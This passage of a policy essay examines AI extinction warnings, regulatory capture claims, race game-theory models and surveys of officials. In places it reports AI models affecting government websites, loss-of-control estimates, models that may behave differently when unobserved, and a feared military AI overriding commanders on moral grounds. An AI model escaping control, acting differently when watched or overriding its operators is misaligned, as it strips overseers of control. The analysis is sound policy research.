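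Sacks repeated the charge in reply to Amodei's November 2026 plan. The plan's audits and other requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now adopting.

Suppose a rule requires an audit that costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would barely notice the expense, but a startup that has raised $5 million would have nothing left. The large company might gain from the rule despite the expense, because it would have fewer competitors.

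This could happen even if Amodei believes his warning, so an official can suspect capture without accusing anyone of lying. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws brought them customers.

How well the charge fits depends on who must follow the rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan as regulation for "all frontier AI companies", which would leave out most startups. The kill-switch bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran likewise covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Thresholds like these largely answer the objection about fixed costs, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can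 download and strip of safeguards. Congress would struggle to exempt small developers and still cover every dangerous model.

The companies could also profit from the warnings without any new law. A claim that a product may become powerful enough to end civilization also implies to investors that it will be extremely valuable. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Curi found regulators wondering whether the AI companies' Friday-night announcements and weekend essays were deliberate attempts to manage damaging stories before their share sales, or just the work of inexperienced staff.

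In Europe, the same warnings can look like a way to avoid regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. When scientists linked smoking to disease in the 1950s, tobacco companies delayed regulation by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic, emphasizing enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and lets the executives argue that only they can control what they have made.

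Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In September 2023, while European lawmakers were still negotiating it, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed, and he writes that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the act. He doubts that the companies secretly planned this and thinks they more likely saw how well the message worked and kept using it.

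This sequence of events suggests that the warning may have changed von der Leyen's position, but it does not show that it did. France, Germany and Italy were also pressing for lighter rules on general-purpose AI models in late 2023, partly to protect European developers, which was a good commercial reason regardless of any warnings about extinction.

Sacks thinks the companies use fear to get regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they use it to escape regulation. A company could want both if it preferred a federal law it could easily follow to stricter rules elsewhere. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block a model, gave critics some evidence for this. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, calls OpenAI's proposals vague and says the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating.

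Anthropic also damaged its credibility with the administration. Amodei attended the White House gathering on September 29 but did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on October 8 and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Still, the company had just spoken to officials at length about future catastrophes without mentioning a smaller problem that directly involved them.

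The Revolving Door Project, which monitors conflicts of interest in government, reports that Sacks himself had hundreds of conflicting investments in AI and cryptocurrency companies while he worked in the White House. It also says that 12 of the 13 members of the council he now helps lead are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Investors in small AI companies would gain from lighter rules, just as large laboratories might gain from heavier ones. An official who rejected every claim from an interested party would have to ignore almost everyone in the debate.

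### Warnings from people who gave something up

The capture argument is much weaker against people who lose money by speaking. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the equity. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers.

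In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. This claim would need evidence of coordination to be persuasive, because any well-timed resignation can look planned to someone who already distrusts the company. Coxon would also have lost his shares even if the resignation had been planned.

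Some of the company heads also held these beliefs before they founded their companies. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Sam Altman made his remark about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. Commercial interest can't have created those fears, though it may well affect the remedies they now propose.

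Sacrifices like Coxon's are good evidence of sincerity, but employees who resign in protest are unrepresentative. They are usually the most frightened, while calmer colleagues stay and say nothing. In Field's small survey, safety researchers firmly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 out of 5), while people in industry leaned toward agreeing (3.57). A skeptic could say that safety researchers chose their jobs because they were already worried. Someone who takes the warnings seriously could reply that these researchers have studied the problem most.

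### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Other critics worry mainly that the warnings distract from present harms, and less about who gives them. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial. Their concern is reasonable because public attention is limited, and people who already lose jobs or benefits because of faulty algorithms have less political influence than the head of an AI company.

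Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction stories make people care less about the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

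In each experiment, participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups. All four groups then rated various outcomes of AI.

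The extinction stories made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. They also rose by 0.12 in the third, but that rise could easily have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

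One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this effect again in the larger third experiment and found no drop. Participants in that experiment also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever stories they had read.

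This is good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make members of the public forget about bias or misinformation, but it is weaker evidence about officials. A survey respondent can worry about many risks at once, but a committee that discusses superintelligence has less time for deepfakes. Kayser-Bril's complaint is about what ends up in laws, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. To test it, researchers would need to compare how legislatures spent their time, or what happened to bills on present harms, before and after the warnings.

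### What these officials want instead

President Trump, who called the danger a "hoax", and Sacks both oppose broad new limits on AI companies. In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own, but should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process for new models. He thinks market pressure and product liability, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer, already discipline the companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

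Liability can work well for ordinary harms. The European Union is extending it to standalone software on December 9, 2026, and injured people there will not have to prove that the developer was careless. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and requires a surviving victim and a company that can pay. Sacks's policy makes sense if extinction is not a serious possibility, but liability would do little to prevent extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

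People who discount the warnings because of present harms usually want more regulation than Sacks does. Kayser-Bril objects to the weakening of the AI Act, and O'Donovan and colleagues want governments to deal with the risks that researchers and the public already share. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarizes a milder position from a UK House of Lords committee, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Yet the committee did not rule out a catastrophe and pointed to the lack of early-warning signs. A government that took this view might put most of its effort into present harms and still pay for some monitoring of advanced models.

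Distrust of the companies can also lead to stricter rules on advanced AI itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Ro Khanna, who wants a global pause on superintelligence, told Curi, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Khanna distrusts the executives about as much as Sacks does, but he takes the danger seriously and concludes that the government should have more control over them. The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still favored a select committee on AI, which could work on many problems besides extinction.

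## How one risk estimate can support opposite policies

Two officials can agree that racing to build advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, yet one can reasonably decide to race while the other decides to slow down. A small decision model shows how, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

### A model with six numbers

Suppose a country with one rival must either race or slow down. An official assigns a catastrophe a loss of 1 and measures every other bad outcome against it.

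| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | Chance of catastrophe if the country races | 0.10 |
| w | Chance that the country wins the race, if it avoids catastrophe | 0.8 |
| L | Loss if the rival wins | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that the rival races even though the country slows down | Varies |
| r | Chance that the rival's racing ends in catastrophe | 0.10 |
| s | Chance of catastrophe if both slow down | 0.02 |

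If the country races, a catastrophe happens with probability x. If it avoids one, the rival may still win, which costs L:

Loss from racing = x + (1 − x)(1 − w)L

With the values in the table, this comes to 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.154.

If the country slows down, the result depends on the rival. A rival that races may cause a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, it wins. A rival that also slows down leaves only the small risk s:

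Loss from slowing = q[r + (1 − r)L] + (1 − q)s

For an official who is 90% sure that the rival will race anyway, slowing down has an expected loss of 0.335, more than twice that of racing. For one who puts that chance at 20%, the expected loss from slowing down is only 0.090, so slowing down is better. The two officials agree about how dangerous AI is and how bad it would be to lose, and disagree only about how likely the rival is to race. The policies tie when that chance is about 38%.

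Now suppose new evidence convinces both officials that the risk is 50%, whichever country races. Racing then has an expected loss of 0.530, and the two options are tied when q is about 0.81, up from 0.38. Anyone whose q lies between those values would switch from racing to slowing down. But the official who puts q at 90% would still race, because slowing down would have an expected loss of 0.587. If the rival will almost certainly race anyway, slowing down avoids little of the danger and gives up the chance to win.

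A different view of losing can also reverse the choice, as the third row below shows for an official whose q is 0.3.

| x and r | L | Loss from racing | Loss from slowing if q = 0.9 | Loss from slowing if q = 0.2 | Value of q at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.335 | 0.090 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.280 | 0.902 | 0.216 | 0.27 |
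| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.530 | 0.587 | 0.146 | 0.81 |

When L is 0, slowing down is better for every q below 1. Choosing L is partly a moral judgment. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent may consider any foreign victory trivial by comparison, while someone who would rather die than live under the rival's government would set L at 1 or higher.

In this model, a higher risk from racing always strengthens the case for restraint, but it may not change the decision. When JD Vance discussed a pause, he questioned whether China would pause too. Persuading him that the risk is 50% instead of 10% might not change his policy, but evidence about whether China would pause could.

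### Where the model is too simple

Officials usually hear an estimate of x, but the benefit of slowing down depends on the gap between x and s. If a mutual slowdown left the risk at 10%, the tie would fall from 0.38 to 0.20, because slowing down would no longer reduce the risk. Most published estimates don't include a figure for s. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came close, with separate figures for slow and rapid progress, but progress can be slow for technical reasons unrelated to policy.

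The danger probably also grows with the intensity of the race. Suppose a race between two countries carries a risk of 0.30, while a rival racing alone creates a risk of 0.10. Slowing down is then very slightly better even for an official who is 90% sure that the rival will race (q = 0.9), with an expected loss of 0.335 compared with 0.342 for racing.

The rival's choice may also depend on the country's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a slowdown might lower q, and an agreement that each side could verify might lower it much further. If such an agreement cut q from 0.9 to 0.2, the official in the original example should switch from racing to slowing down, even though the risk from racing would still be 10%.

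Other corrections favor racing. Slowing down delays medical treatments and economic growth. If that delay counts as a loss of 0.05, the tie falls to 0.24, and if it counts as more than 0.134, racing is better even against a rival that is certain to slow down. The rival may also be less careful. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.20 and the country's own is still 0.10, the tie falls to 0.32. This difference in care is the basis for arguing that the more careful side should lead, but its effect is modest with these numbers.

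A government also has options besides racing and slowing down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. These preparations would mainly reduce L in the model, which would also make slowing down less risky.

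### How fear of losing creates danger

The small model takes the chance of catastrophe as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents an early formal model of an AI race, instead derives it from the competitors' choices. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner skipped, the more likely it is to cause a disaster.

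Their "enmity" e is the same quantity as L. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another number, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, the gap between the most and least skilled teams possible is worth as much as abandoning every precaution. If none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is

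1 − µ/(en)

whenever µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With µ = 1 and two teams at full enmity, the chance is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. These percentages depend on the assumed values, but the direction matters for policy. In this model, a higher L makes each competitor take more risks, which raises x. Politicians who convince both countries that defeat would be unbearable may therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

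Armstrong and his colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. In the first example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when both teams know each other's skill, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skip precautions.

### When a mutual slowdown can last

Officials who say that everyone would prefer to slow down but nobody can risk it are describing what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculated when this description fits. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both bear the expected harm from a catastrophe.

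Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. A country has a 50% chance of winning if both choose the same pace, and an 80% chance if it accelerates while the other does not. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains it 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the expected loss from catastrophe is below 18, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement is likely to fail. If it is above 18, they are in a coordination game, and neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too.

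Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the slower pace brings good returns in the meantime. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival does, but the threat works only if that country can detect the rival's acceleration. Root (2026) likewise found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that accumulate over time to the model can create conditions for cooperation.

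*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, shows that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the chance of doom and on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on L, how bad it would be to lose, because a country that is sure its rival has stopped can't lose to it. L is therefore irrelevant to whether a trusted agreement would hold, but it matters a great deal in the small model because it determines how much trust the country needs before it stops. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view in *The Manhattan Trap* and call the contest a "trust dilemma".

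Tan (2025) disagrees that a bigger danger encourages restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race that is already under way and in which the loser gets almost nothing. Because a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, the harm cancels out when each side decides whether to wait. Tan concludes that even frightening accidents would not slow such a race. The small model gives the same result when q is 1 and both countries are equally dangerous.

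Tan and the RAND team disagree more about timing than about danger. The RAND model covers a period when each country can still choose its pace, whereas Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Tan proposes sharing the winner's gains and making developers liable for unsafe AI. Sharing the gains would lower L, making it easier to hold back.

Leaders and followers may also need different amounts of persuasion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. They then calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with how good winning is, before a country would pause. In a winner-takes-all race between equals, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

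- A country would join a pause that its rival was keeping if catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
- It would pause while its rival raced only if catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad.
- If one country had a 73% chance of winning when both acted alike, it would join a mutual pause at 0.4, but its rival would join only at 2.8.

A country can rationally pause alone in this model because it still has some chance of winning safely, which the small model rules out. The last result is a problem for Washington because the American lead means the United States has less to lose by pausing, but it also gives China more reason to keep going and catch up. Roussel and his colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, and they cite Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less clear than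 they suggest. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Companies face the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and model two companies that would each stop if the other did. If a company is too slow to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. When each company thinks its rival is probably reckless and will never stop, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster, even if both are in fact rational.

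At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, because each loses less by waiting. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again instead of stopping for good. Even purely selfish companies will pace themselves if the danger is high enough, but hidden models make this harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival can respond.

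Inspectors would therefore have to show each side whether the other had slowed down. But if they also revealed how close the two sides were, they could give the leading side the reason to cut corners that Armstrong and his colleagues describe.

### Would China slow down too?

The United States has not slowed its AI development, so nobody has observed how China would respond. The evidence is mostly Chinese rules and statements, which show concern about losing control of AI but no willingness to stop developing it.

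In September 2024, China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework which said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In May 2026, the regulator helped issue guidelines that require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to block improper behavior and recover from it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In a July speech, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked how people can get along with thinking machines, according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026).

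These measures make it less plausible that Beijing thinks the danger is imaginary. A government that wants to control its AI could benefit from a mutual slowdown. But Beijing may also believe it can control AI while developing it quickly, and its rules so far are consistent with that. When Amodei and others called for a slower pace in September, Beijing dismissed the idea (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). China's standards allow outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic wants.

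Diplomacy between China and the United States has produced contact but no limits on AI development. Officials from the two countries held their first AI talks under their economic consultation mechanism in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a further dialogue by November. The White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as having no major breakthroughs.

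Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later in November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

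Chinese officials also have to estimate how likely the United States is to show restraint, and Trump's promise to keep the American lead gives them little reason to expect it. Small reciprocal steps would provide better evidence than more speeches. If Washington required a wait between models, like Anthropic's 14-day one, and offered to extend it once Chinese developers adopted the same rule, it could learn something about China's willingness to show restraint while giving up little. A refusal would also be evidence, though it might mean only that China wanted to catch up first.

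For larger steps, officials need to know whether inspectors could find a secret training project before it produced a decisive lead. The two governments could test this by having each try to hide computing work from the other's inspectors at agreed sites. Even if inspections worked during development, they might not be enough. Tan warns that an agreement could become unstable near the end, when a country might break it and finish first.

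### Evidence about losing and about the danger

L depends largely on whether the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that it could. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. It was also the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not subdue the Soviet Union. But a superintelligence might give its owner a much greater advantage than the United States had in any of these cases, so they can't settle the question.

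A more direct test is whether the leading developer pulls further ahead of its followers as AI does more of the research. L should be high if it does and low if followers keep catching up within months.

Mateusz also points out that AI might be capable of overthrowing human civilization without reliably helping any government defeat another. Someone who believes this should set x high and L low, the combination that most favors restraint. This view is uncommon in Washington, where officials who expect AI to be extremely powerful usually expect whoever builds it to wield that power.

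Researchers can't measure x through repeated experiments, but they can test whether methods that control today's models still work on stronger ones, and whether models that seem obedient behave differently when they think nobody is watching. They can also compare how companies behave under more and less competitive pressure. If developers shorten safety testing whenever a rival is about to release a model, that would support the claim that racing raises the risk. If an extra six months of testing finds serious faults that developers can fix, that would show that slowing down reduces the risk. Such evidence could move an official from supporting racing to supporting restraint even if the headline estimate stayed at 10%.

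## What officials say the risk is, and what they propose

Few researchers have asked officials to put a number on the danger from AI. The most detailed attempt is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. IST collected the responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general recall that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. IST likewise asked respondents how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable.

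Eighty-seven percent of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former undersecretaries and retired generals. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked at the Defense Department, but only 17% had worked in or for Congress, so the survey is better evidence about the executive branch than about legislators.

IST found these people through professional contacts and their recommendations, invited 350, and offered $150 to those who finished. Most already worked on AI risks or opportunities, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported and partnered on the project. Its involvement could have affected which questions IST asked and which results IST publicized,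 although IST kept individual answers confidential.

### The odds that national security practitioners give

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
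| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% |
| How high a chance of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

These practitioners think people are far more likely to lose control of AI than to be killed by it. Someone who gives a 33% chance of losing control and a 4% chance of catastrophe implies that at most about one in eight losses of control would kill 10 million people by 2050. Those answers are consistent if people lose control gradually, and 39% of respondents ranked "humans gradually ceding agency" among their top three threats. But respondents may also have answered each question without comparing the numbers, as many AI researchers seem to have done in the 2023 survey.

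*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the second question as being about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave out that condition when they summarize the question. Without it, a respondent could count a temporary loss of control, such as an AI agent escaping for a weekend.

The Institute for Security and Technology also made the answers sound more alarming than they were. Its press release reported the median estimate as a share of respondents, saying that 33% expected AI to escape control within ten years. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that this will happen. But with a median of 33%, at least half of them thought AI was more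 likely not to escape control.

The most widely publicized result was that 61% put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable. This result compares two answers about a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people, though Tkeshelashvili has described it as a finding about loss of control. Only 56 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the risk lower. The 61% combines the first two groups, a total of 34 people. Because the answers were ranges, those in the second group might have put the risk slightly above or below their limit, so only the 45% clearly thought the risk was too high.

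Respondents' limits varied widely, and about one in eight would set theirs at a 20% chance of catastrophe or higher. These respondents could accept almost any estimate in the survey and still want America to push ahead.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Tkeshelashvili is sure that the summer's incidents would have affected the answers, so the survey is a useful baseline but may not reflect what respondents think now.

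### The measures they favor

Respondents rated testing and evaluation as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. About three quarters gave it a four or five on a five-point scale (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report 74% in one place and 79% in another). Technical safeguards came close behind. International coordination came last, at 44%, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a treaty will answer the race argument.

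Respondents were more willing to support specific prohibitions. Ninety-six percent said only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 67% wanted to forbid autonomous cyber operations. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed them. Of the 42 cybersecurity specialists who answered a separate set of questions, 93% favored mandatory rules on the cyber risks of AI.

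These measures mostly concern how governments and armies use AI. None of the survey's 58 findings is about a pause, a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence, so they do not measure support for the Sanders–Casar bill. The closest question was about which kind of AI system developers should prioritize. Only 10% of respondents chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the kind the leading companies are trying to build. Those who preferred other systems would not necessarily support a ban on this kind.

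### What legislators say

British legislators answered a much narrower question. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the polling company Yonder surveyed 102 members of the UK Parliament in January 2026. Teneo is a consultancy that helps companies with their communications, and it wanted to know which arguments about AI work. Yonder listed six arguments against using more AI in Britain and asked which would be most persuasive to MPs:

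- 31% chose fraud and abuse.
- 29% chose unpredictable harms, including "large-scale or irreversible harm".
- 17% chose the loss of middle-income jobs.
- The rest chose damage to the creative industries, the use of electricity and other resources, or surveillance and bias.

Teneo presents these answers as politicians' concerns, but an MP who dismisses the risk of extinction could still think the argument persuades colleagues. The second option also combined two ideas, that AI is developing faster than regulation and that it might do irreversible damage. The survey therefore shows that many MPs think warnings of this kind are persuasive in Parliament, but not how many MPs believe them.

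The same MPs also chose the reassurance they thought would most persuade their colleagues. A third picked the claim that AI will augment more jobs than it replaces, and a quarter picked keeping a human involved in decisions. Only 14% chose stricter rules and testing for the riskiest systems, and 10% chose the government's own tests of advanced models. Teneo advises companies to offer Westminster reassurance on "long-term fundamentals, not quick policy fixes". If MPs judge their colleagues correctly, a company could reassure many MPs without agreeing to any new safety rule.

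No comparable survey of US Congress members exists. In January 2026, an independent researcher instead reviewed every member's public statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for the statements, and another, GPT-4o, scored how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about a danger to all humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

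The first model found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. There was no obvious split between the parties, though most of those who worried most about extinction were Democrats. Concern about China was common in both parties, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to talk only about China. About a third of the 20 or so who seemed to take AGI seriously spoke mainly about winning the race and hardly mentioned extinction.

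Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Bill Foster, three of the members most concerned about safety, had studied or worked with AI. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, has become much more worried over the past five years. He compares the development of AI to evolution, which has produced many animals that survive by deceiving others. Three people are too few to show that technical knowledge causes concern, and researchers who know far more about AI disagree with each other.

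The researcher checked the quotations he published but only a sample of the scores, which he warned were noisy. For example, the review classed Elissa Slotkin as mostly worried about losing to China, although in the statement it quoted, she compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked who should use it and under what rules. By December she was calling for a joint congressional committee on AI. Members who have said nothing may have views, and those who speak may be telling voters what they want to hear.

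A newer review found much more concern. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded the statements first, and Amram then checked almost every senator's grade but was less thorough with the House.

The rise from about 20 members to 162 exaggerates the change. Amram counted concern about catastrophic risk, which doesn't require a belief in AGI, and included newly elected members. A public record also tends to grow, because a member who expressed alarm once in September still counts in November. But the September warnings prompted dozens of members to speak, so some of the increase is probably real.

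Even a member's alarm can be hard to classify. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April that turned to fears of destruction. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about AI-generated pornography of real people. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from killing an enemy because it considered the attack immoral. That is also a fear of losing control, but it could lead him to want more obedient military AI without limiting how powerful it becomes.

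In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). In a survey of congressional aides described in IFS's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. Neither result shows how dangerous these people think AI is.

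### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Older surveys of local officials show how quickly support for regulation can grow. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
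|---|---|---|
| All officials who thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who thought so | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who thought so | 43% | 68% |
| Officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support rose most among Republicans. Hatz and colleagues can't say how much of the change ChatGPT caused, since much else happened that year, including the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The harms officials most often expected were less remote than extinction. Across the two surveys, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation.

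More than half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Many, then, wanted another level of government to regulate AI.

### The risk-policy gap

The risk-policy gap is the difference between how serious an official says the danger is and how strong the measures are that the official supports. Researchers need both answers from the same person to measure it. If one poll shows that officials are worried and another shows that officials oppose a ban, the worried officials may not be the ones who oppose it.

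Respondents to the IST survey estimated the risks and also said how they would weigh the speed of AI development against safety. The largest group, 38%, wanted a balanced approach. Another 32% favored safety and 29% favored speed, though only 2% strongly prioritized it.

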